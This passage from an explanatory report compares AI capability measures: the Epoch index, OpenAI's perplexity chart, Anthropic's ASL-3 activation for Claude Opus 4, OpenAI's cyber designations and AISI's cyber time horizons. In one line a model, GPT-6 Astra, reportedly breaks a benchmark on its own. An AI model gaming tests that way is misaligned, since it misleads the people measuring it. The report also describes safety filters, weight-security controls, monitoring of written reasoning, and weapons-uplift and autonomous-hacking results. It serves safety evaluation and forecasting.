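Suppose that the 140 model took only the older test and the 170 model only the newer one. Both scored 73%, so their scores alone don't show which is more capable. The 150 model took both tests and scored 88% on the older and 27% on the newer, which means the newer test is 30 index points harder. The 170 model must then be 30 points ahead of the 140 model. Epoch's calculation does this with many models and tests at once, which is why Epoch keeps old, saturated benchmarks in the index.

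The formula depends only on the difference between *C* and *D*, so the zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 at medium reasoning 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

The formula also helps to explain the jump on FrontierMath. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the index rose by about 16 points. For a benchmark score to rise from 5% to 97.6% over that distance, the slope must be about 0.4, four times as steep as in the invented example. Scores on such a test climb from 10% to 90% in about 11 points, or nine months at the index's recent pace. The calculation is rough because the problems changed and Astra is unusually strong in mathematics, but it shows that a large jump on one test is compatible with steady progress overall.

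The index has risen at a steady rate since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth accelerated by 90% in April of that year, to about 15 points a year, which implies about eight before. A later Epoch analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested for the change by fitting several kinds of curve and checking how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's 50% horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The paper considered only a single date on which the pace might shift, so its method can miss a gradual change, and Epoch AI lists this among the things to improve.

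The newest published values fit the trend. On 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon 166 points, level with Claude Fable 5.1, and placed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied above them. According to Hong, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top by November. The rise from 150 in August 2025 to 166 in September 2026 is almost exactly 15 points a year, so forecasters who already expected that trend had no reason to change their timelines.

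A single combined score doesn't show how a model's strengths differ by field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Lee gives Astra 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, below Fable 5.1's software score of 167. Someone forecasting when AI will speed up AI research would probably give software more weight. Todd takes this view in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and prefers Anthropic's internal index, which he guesses contains more coding and agentic work (tasks in which the model acts over many steps). On that index, Claude Mythos appeared to represent six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates of its score on Epoch's index put it close to the trend, but those estimates were converted from Anthropic's data.

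The index also covers only what people have turned into benchmarks, and its two leaders still failed Hong's test of real work. Epoch's description of the index at launch as "saturation-proof" is too strong, because the top of the scale always depends on the few tests that the best models have not yet mastered. In the invented example, a model's rise from 170 to 180 adds only one point to its score on the older test, a gain easily lost in noise.

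### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It charts how well the company's base models have predicted text since GPT-3.5, a measurement that developers normally keep secret. A base model is the product of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Developers then train it further to make an assistant or a reasoning model.

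Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The testers take a text, note the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative natural logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities. If a model gave four successive tokens 50%, 80%, 10% and 90%, the terms are 0.69, 0.22, 2.30 and 0.11, and the log-perplexity is 0.83. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to that power, here 2.3, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

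OpenAI measures this on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. Pachocki matches levels of the measure to the abilities that appeared at each level.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
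| 0.76 | 2.1 | A run of solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot name |

He admits that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. This weakens the measure as a signpost. A forecaster can estimate when a model will reach 0.70, but the table gives no independent way to tell what that model will be able to do.

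In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 published models for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after the trend broke in February. At the newer rate, a company would go from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 window in five or six months, compared with about three years at the older rate. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and computing investments and less to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models.

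The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who writes as thezvi, collects the doubts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks possible but unlikely. Another concern is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 100. Its log-perplexity, the loss per token, is 0.91 if the passage is cut into 110 tokens and 1.0 if it is cut into 100 longer ones, although the model predicts the passage equally well. If OpenAI did not correct for such a change, and the new tokenizer cut code into fewer pieces, the chart would understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the break. The tokenizer change would not by itself produce the steep fall afterwards.

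A larger weakness is that perplexity misses most of the capability gains between 2023 and 2025. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. GPT-5, released between them, had a time horizon about 60 times GPT-4's on METR's January suite. The gains came largely from training after pretraining, and Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning (working through a problem in writing) greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity.

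Pachocki nevertheless wants developers to agree not to go past a certain level, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading models' written reasoning. In effect, this would turn a point on a trend line into a safety tier, defined by a number instead of the verbal descriptions in current policies. One advantage over a limit on computing power is that perplexity also reflects gains from better algorithms.

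Outsiders can read the values off the chart, refit the slope as METR did, and compare the dates with the models' results on public tests, but they cannot recalculate any value because the test text is private company code and the base models are not public. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, no figures from other laboratories are available, and different training data and tokenizers would make them hard to compare. Mowshowitz proposes that each company start by publishing how its own models' values change over time, since the direction and speed of change would be informative even if the values were not comparable between companies.

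### The measures on the four criteria

For the public, single benchmarks are the fastest of these signals. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores came out the day OpenAI began releasing the model. The index takes longer because a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Epoch had no official score for Mythos when Todd wrote about it. Inside a company, perplexity is available earlier than either, since the base model exists before the finished product. But the public only learned in late November of a break that METR dates to February.

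A developer can raise a benchmark score without a more capable model by training on leaked or similar problems, writing a better harness, or letting the model spend more effort on each question. Comparisons can also shift with the models' settings and the tasks counted, as OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November shows. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam. Astra ran at its "xhigh" setting and was scored on all 122 tasks. Fable ran at its maximum setting and was scored on 113, because the leaderboard had dropped nine tasks on which a fallback model stepped in. Those nine are 7% of the exam, enough to move the result by a few points either way.

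Companies also choose which results to display. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, observes that OpenAI's launch charts favoured tests on which its models matched Claude at far lower cost. On an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 led at its maximum setting but tied with Astra at 62 on "xhigh", so the ranking depended on a setting that few readers would notice. Models can also exploit a test on their own. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch's board-game benchmark.

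The ECI is harder for a developer to inflate because one contaminated test is only a small part of a broad set of results. This protection is much weaker for a model with scores on only four benchmarks. Epoch's own changes can shift the scores more easily. Epoch adds benchmarks, and in 2026 it changed its statistical method. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's analysis and 166 in the October newsletter. The choice of anchor can also shift the scale. Todd had heard that Anthropic anchored its own index to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than the one Epoch used, which made all of Anthropic's numbers too high.

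A developer can lower perplexity by putting more code of the right kind into the training mix. If companies adopted a perplexity limit, a developer close to it would instead gain from using a test text that is harder to predict, or from moving effort into later training that perplexity does not measure. OpenAI's reason for choosing its own dataset, that its researchers rely on it, is defensible, but a shared limit could not rest on a text that one company owns.

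Percentages are easy to misread because they look easy to understand. Readers may conclude from a score of 99.9% on a test with "AGI" in its name that artificial general intelligence has arrived, though the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming this. An index value of 166 misleads fewer people because it conveys so little. It is not 11% better than 150, since the index's zero point is arbitrary, and it resembles an IQ score only by accident. Lower perplexity is better, and the measure takes a page to explain. Hindustan Times reported that Pachocki believed benchmarks were largely saturated when GPT-4 arrived, but he had said this only of the benchmarks in use at the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

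A benchmark distinguishes models best in the middle of its range. One problem on FrontierMath Tier 4 is worth 2.3 percentage points, which is precise enough at 50% but useless at 98%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans about half a year of progress at the current rate, so the index cannot firmly rank models two points apart. No model can reach zero perplexity, because some text is unpredictable, and OpenAI does not know the lowest achievable value. Pachocki expects apparent progress to slow as models approach that value, while each smaller gain corresponds to a larger increase in ability.

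## Claude Opus 4 and AI Safety Level 3, May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard for the first time on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It put Opus 4 under ASL-3 and kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, which had covered all its earlier models. The reason for the activation was Opus 4's potential to help someone build a biological weapon, which neither METR's time horizons nor Epoch's index measures.

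### A precaution planned in advance

The activation concerned the CBRN-3 threshold, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use such weapons. Anthropic's announcement, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, explains that the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, and might remove them if further tests placed the model below the threshold. Anthropic's test report, the *System Card* (2025), calls the activation a "precautionary, provisional action".

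The announcement presents activating ASL-3 as something the policy allowed but did not require. As it describes the policy, however, the higher standard applies whenever Anthropic has not determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not clearly rule out ASL-3 risks for Opus 4, so the rule arguably left it no choice. This matters to forecasters because a voluntary precaution mostly reflects the company's attitude to risk, while a compulsory one reflects a test result.

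The timing suggests a voluntary precaution. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a companion report on the safeguards, the company made the decision after releasing its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to qualify for ASL-2, but it had improved on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore chose to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model, even if it had not determined by then that the model needed it. The company wanted to have the protections ready early and start finding their faults.

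If Anthropic would have activated ASL-3 for almost any flagship model that spring, the activation was nearly as likely for a weak model as for a strong one, so its likelihood ratio was close to one. The decision may have depended partly on capability, though. Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 because Opus 4 had clearly beaten its predecessor on key tests, and a flagship that showed no improvement might have launched under ASL-2. Even so, a forecaster could learn more from the test results than from the ASL-3 label.

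Anthropic trained separate models to read users' requests and Opus 4's answers in real time and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. It also put in place more than 100 security controls to protect Opus 4's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that copying such a large file would take long enough for someone to notice. The filters use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. A company that accepts these drawbacks probably takes the risk seriously, so an activation is stronger evidence than a statement alone.

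### What the tests found

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A rule-out test checks for an ability that a threshold requires, so a model that fails it is below the threshold. A rule-in test can show that a model has crossed the threshold, but it is much harder to run because it usually involves human participants. Most of the tests were rule-out tests.

The most important result came from an exercise in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 with safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic defines uplift as the ratio of the assisted score to the control score, which is about 2.5 for Opus 4.

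| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning exercise, uplift | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Same | | 64% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

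Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, so the risk was still acceptable by the stated threshold. But Anthropic judged the result too close to that limit to rule out ASL-3. That was reasonable because the groups were small and their scores had a margin of 13 points either way. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.9.

The other results were mixed. Opus 4 passed the rule-in bar on one of the two virology tasks but did no better than its predecessor on the weapons questions. Every participant in the planning exercise made at least one critical mistake. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the models over three days, found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process but still made errors that would have caused many real attackers to fail.

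Some tests had become saturated, which made it harder to rule out dangerous capabilities. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the average expert score of 22.1% that Anthropic used for comparison on a set of virology questions with images. But saturation was not the main reason for the activation. Opus 4 was clearly ahead of Sonnet 4 on the planning exercise and the virology tasks, which could still distinguish between the models.

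### How readers and traders took it

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, was less guarded in an interview with TIME. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes him on whether someone could use the model to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu: "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Readers of TIME and of the system card could easily have come away with different ideas of what Anthropic had found. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, described the measures as a defence against people developing chemical or nuclear weapons, though the new filters initially covered neither.

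The few people who bet on the activation thought it was likely. On Manifold's play-money market *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, the chance of this happening before the end of 2025 was 59% when 20 people had traded, and 72% in April 2025, when 27 had.

After the announcement the price reached 89%. The market's creator was about to settle it as "yes" when a trader pointed out that Anthropic had not claimed that Opus 4 was an ASL-3 system. The rules required Anthropic to announce this "clearly, credibly, and without hedging", so the creator decided to wait for a final determination. The price had fallen by more than half because of that wording by the time Forecasting AI Futures quoted it at 37%, so a forecaster who took the 37% as a measure of the model's abilities would have misread it.

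Other markets on the same event settled differently. Mowshowitz's Manifold market, *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, settled as "yes" on 23 May, the day after the release. One trader objected that the question was about a model's capabilities rather than its safeguards. Another replied that a model that needs the ASL-3 precautions is an ASL-3 model. In Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?*, the creator counted the announcement provisionally and waited six months in case Anthropic moved Opus 4 back to ASL-2, and the market settled in November.

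A question about the safeguards alone, such as whether Anthropic would release a model under the ASL-3 standard by a given date, could have been resolved on 22 May without dispute.

### The same model on METR's chart

On METR's tests, Opus 4 trailed o3, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post from the time, gives METR's first time-horizon figure for Opus 4 as 80 minutes, compared with 90 for o3. The table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also puts o3 ahead on both task suites.

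| Model | Original suite, minutes | January 2026 suite, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 (38–132) | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 (56–215) | |

The intervals for Opus 4 and o3 overlap almost completely, so METR's data cannot show which was better. They do show that the first ASL-3 model was not a leap in general ability. It would therefore have been wrong to read the activation as a sign of faster progress, and nothing in METR's chart looked unusual that May.

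Sonnet 4's horizon was only 13% shorter than Opus 4's, yet Anthropic gave the two models different tiers. The gap was much larger on the planning exercise, where the uplift was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The designation therefore contained information about biology that the capability trend did not.

Anthropic's policy also had a checkpoint for autonomy, which is closer to what METR measures. A model would reach it by being able to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of 42 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, below the threshold of more than half. It passed a METR test on removing near-duplicate lines from a file, succeeding in 15 of 46 runs against a threshold of 20%, but Anthropic judged that test saturated and gave it no further weight. All the Anthropic researchers in an internal survey agreed that the model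 could not do the work of an entry-level colleague by itself. This fits METR's figure of well under two hours, so a forecaster would have drawn the same conclusion about autonomy from the policy tests as from the trend.

### One label for nine months

Opus 4.1 followed in August 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, all under the same ASL-3 standard as Opus 4. Over the 259 days from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose sevenfold, from 101 minutes to about 12 hours, or 2.8 doublings.

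Measurement error cannot explain a rise of that size. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If Opus 4's true horizon were twice its estimate and Opus 4.6's were half its estimate, Opus 4.6's horizon would still be nearly 80% longer.

The policy also allows smaller upgrades without a full assessment. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* says the company must repeat its tests only if a model is notably more capable, defined as at least four times the effective computing power, or if six months' worth of further training and similar improvements have accumulated. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic ran only voluntary automated tests. On METR's original suite, its time horizon was a third longer than Opus 4's, but the confidence intervals overlap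 too much to be sure of the gain.

The long wait for Anthropic's next level, ASL-4, is easier to defend in biology. That level was for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources, and a model may get much better at software without coming near that. But a forecaster who knew only the safety level could not have told Opus 4 from Opus 4.6 in either biology or software.

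The February 2026 policy rewrite broke the series. It sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon, much as CBRN-3 did. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic's flagship models already had the ASL-3 protections, so a better model could no longer cause a new activation at CB-1, and attention moved to whether Anthropic could still rule out CB-2.

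This change makes the designations harder to compare over time. A model can improve a great deal between helping a novice copy a known weapon and helping experts invent one without triggering any public event. Forecasting questions about "ASL-4" may also never resolve clearly, because Anthropic now frames its findings in terms of thresholds. To compare models from before and after the change, a forecaster has to use test scores, and the tests change too.

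### The promise to define ASL-4

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day of the Opus 4 release, Obsolete reported that Anthropic's latest policy, updated eight days earlier, did not publicly define ASL-4. Yet Anthropic had just announced that Opus 4 did not need the ASL-4 standard.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 text was outdated. A revision in October 2024 had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards and dropped the requirement to define later levels in advance. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to those thresholds, and that Anthropic was to have these before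 it trained an ASL-3 model. The 2025 policy did not include them.

Anthropic and its critics disagree partly about what a level is. In 2023 a level described a model. On that view, a company about to build a level-3 system should already know how it will recognise level 4, and a few sentences about thresholds are not enough. If a level is instead a set of safeguards, the company can write the next set when it needs it. They also disagree about how a company may withdraw a promise. Anthropic pointed to its procedure, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to account. It had also disclosed the change, but in a marked-up PDF linked from its list of versions, not in the list itself. Obsolete argues that a change this important needs a clearer notice,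 which seems right, since few readers would compare two versions of a policy line by line.

Anthropic could also have argued that it did not yet have to keep the promise, because it had never determined that Opus 4 was at ASL-3. That would have been consistent with the rest of its announcement. It would also have meant that a precautionary designation brings in a tier's safeguards but postpones the company's other obligations.

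The dispute affects how much weight to give the statement about ASL-4. Anthropic's system card describes its work on ASL-4 threats as still preliminary. Two of its ASL-4 tests, a set of creative biology questions and two days of conversations between an outside expert and the model, had no clear passing threshold. A third had six computing tasks with numerical thresholds, and the models scored clearly below the lower threshold on four of them. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on the creative biology questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41, which supports the finding that Opus 4 had not advanced much in this respect. But without a clear threshold, outsiders could not tell how close Opus 4 was to the next level.

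The threshold for autonomy had also risen. A comment on Manifold quotes the 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and set the warning level at half of the tasks. By 2025, the model had to solve more than half of the 42 software problems on average over ten runs. The two tests used different tasks, so nobody can calculate exactly how much the threshold rose. But a model that solved every task only once in ten tries would have easily reached the 2023 warning level and would score 10% on the later test. The later test may be better, since a model that fails nine times out of ten is not very useful. But a forecaster in 2023 who expected ASL-3 because of autonomy was predicting that a model would reach a much lower threshold than the one Anthropic used in 2025.

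### The laboratory trial

The planning exercise tested what people could write in two days. Growing cells and making a virus also take manual skill, and Anthropic warns in its system card that text-based trials are much weaker proxies for real-world conditions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025.

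The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without the filters that block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in research. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to choose. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

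The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. That difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

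After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

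The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often proposed wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did not do better, though all had received four hours of training in using them.

The uplift of 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable applies to the entire path to a weapon, so it can't be compared directly with the trial's result for a typical task. The whole interval for a typical task is below 2.8, but small gains at each step can multiply. Three steps at 1.42 each, the trial's unrounded estimate, would give an uplift of about 2.9 if success on one step did not affect success on the next. The completion rates show no such compounding, but only nine people finished the sequence, too few to rule it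 out.

The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and joining the steps into one continuous project. But a determined attacker might be better than these volunteers at getting help from a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, which a safety tier is meant to cover.

The result is consistent with the ASL-3 activation, because Anthropic had claimed only that it could not rule out the risk, and a trial this small cannot rule it out either. But the result is evidence against treating the activation as proof that AI could already make novices capable of building weapons. Forecasting AI Futures put its median date for that ability in late 2025, and the trial does not support moving that date to May because of the activation.

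The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 272 days after the activation. By then Anthropic had released three more flagship models, and the newest had a time horizon about seven times as long as Opus 4's. If Anthropic had waited for this trial before adding safeguards, Opus 4 would have been without them for its first nine months.

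## OpenAI's cyber designations and the measured cyber trend, 2026

Anthropic's ASL-3 activation concerned biology, which the public trends do not cover, but in cybersecurity safety designations can be compared more closely with measured trends. In 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time and later declared another Critical. Over the same months, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how long a cyber task leading models could finish and whether they could complete a long simulated attack.

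| Date | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Expects its models to reach High soon | Estimates that the cyber horizon doubles every 8 months |
| February 2026 | Treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High (5 February) | Estimates 4.7 months, internally |
| April 2026 | | Reports that Claude Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | | Publishes the 4.7 months, says two new models beat both trends, and reports 6 of 10 for a later Mythos Preview |
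| August 2026 | Cannot rule out Critical for Astra (7 August) | |
| September 2026 | Declares Astra Critical (1 September) | |

### High, as a precaution

OpenAI had previously used its High tier for biology, with the July 2025 release of ChatGPT Agent (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). In cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". For example, the model might carry out entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets by itself, or automatically find and exploit useful flaws.

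OpenAI's test scores made the designation predictable. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a test system to retrieve hidden text. In November GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. OpenAI wrote that month that it expected its models to cross the High threshold "in the near future", and in December it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* describes its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, as "very capable" in cybersecurity but still below High.

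GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it has no definitive evidence that the model reaches High, but cannot rule it out. OpenAI had studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose one test for each skill and set a threshold on each. Passing all three is necessary for High but does not prove it, because the tests lack active defenders and cover only some kinds of target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

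GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on professional capture-the-flag challenges, and its score on real flaws in web applications rose only from 87% to 90%, a gain of about one challenge out of 34. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High because it lacked consistency, which OpenAI measures with the web test. If GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on that test, solving one more challenge was enough to pass it.

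The third test consists of 15 simulated networks, and a model passes a network if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 networks (53%) and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 (80%). The newer model passed five that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed and failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed two of those five in November, but no earlier OpenAI model had passed the other three. The advance is real but smaller than the rise in score suggests.

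Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for their developers, found similarly mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks, 86% to 68%, but it was slightly worse at researching and exploiting vulnerabilities and about equal at evading detection. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls High "a conservative deployment posture". A forecaster who already had the November scores would have learned little from the designation beyond the date when OpenAI could no longer confidently rule out High capability.

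### Critical, as a finding

OpenAI gave its later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the same High designation until August. Then OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It had run the tests over the previous few days and reached the conclusion the night before.

To reach Critical, a model must either exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. The wording in August and September 2026 was the same as in April 2025, so OpenAI did not lower the threshold to include Astra or raise it to exclude it, even though it was rewriting the framework at the time.

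On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) moved from "cannot rule out" to "we now believe Astra meets" the Critical threshold. OpenAI had never said it believed GPT-5.3-Codex met the High threshold, so the Critical designation is a stronger claim about a model than the February one, even apart from the higher tier.

The evidence was also stronger. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system, told it to find unknown flaws and break in, and supervised without offering ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which it broke into after 12 more hours. It compromised the operating system within 12 hours. On a separate set of 22 programs like those OpenAI uses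 internally, where all but one of the flaws were new, Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

These results fall short of the written definition in places. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI does not show success at "all severity levels". Irregular tested a wider range of targets. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol, and found new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own plain-language version of the threshold is easier to meet, since it requires finding unknown flaws and ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" and does not mention severity. The framework lets OpenAI's safety group weigh all the evidence together, so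 the decision was within the rules, but another company could have read the same results and kept Astra at High.

OpenAI retired two tests it had used for the High designation, the capture-the-flag set and the web applications, because they had become saturated. On one public replacement, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning setting, possibly in part because it had seen the flaws in training. In one task, it failed with the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI then built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did far better than Sol. Because the two designations rest on different tests, readers cannot measure the change between them from OpenAI's published scores alone.

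### What AISI measured

AISI's cyber horizon works like METR's. The main differences are that it includes only cyber tasks and usually uses an 80% success level. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Experts completed over a third of the tasks while being timed, and AISI uses estimated times for the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps old and new models comparable but understates what the newer ones can do.

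AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives successive estimates of the doubling time. The estimate fell from 8 months in November 2025, or growth of 2.8 times a year, to 4.7 months in February 2026, or 5.9 times a year. Leaving any single model out of the February calculation gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software data over the same period, so the two sets of tasks gave nearly the same rate.

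Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, doubling every 4.7 months gives roughly 40 minutes by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Starting from four times Sonnet 4.5's figure would still give less than three hours. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

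AISI could not determine the new time horizons from these scores. The longest task takes experts 12 hours, only six take more than eight hours, and few people have been timed on those six. AISI therefore left open whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

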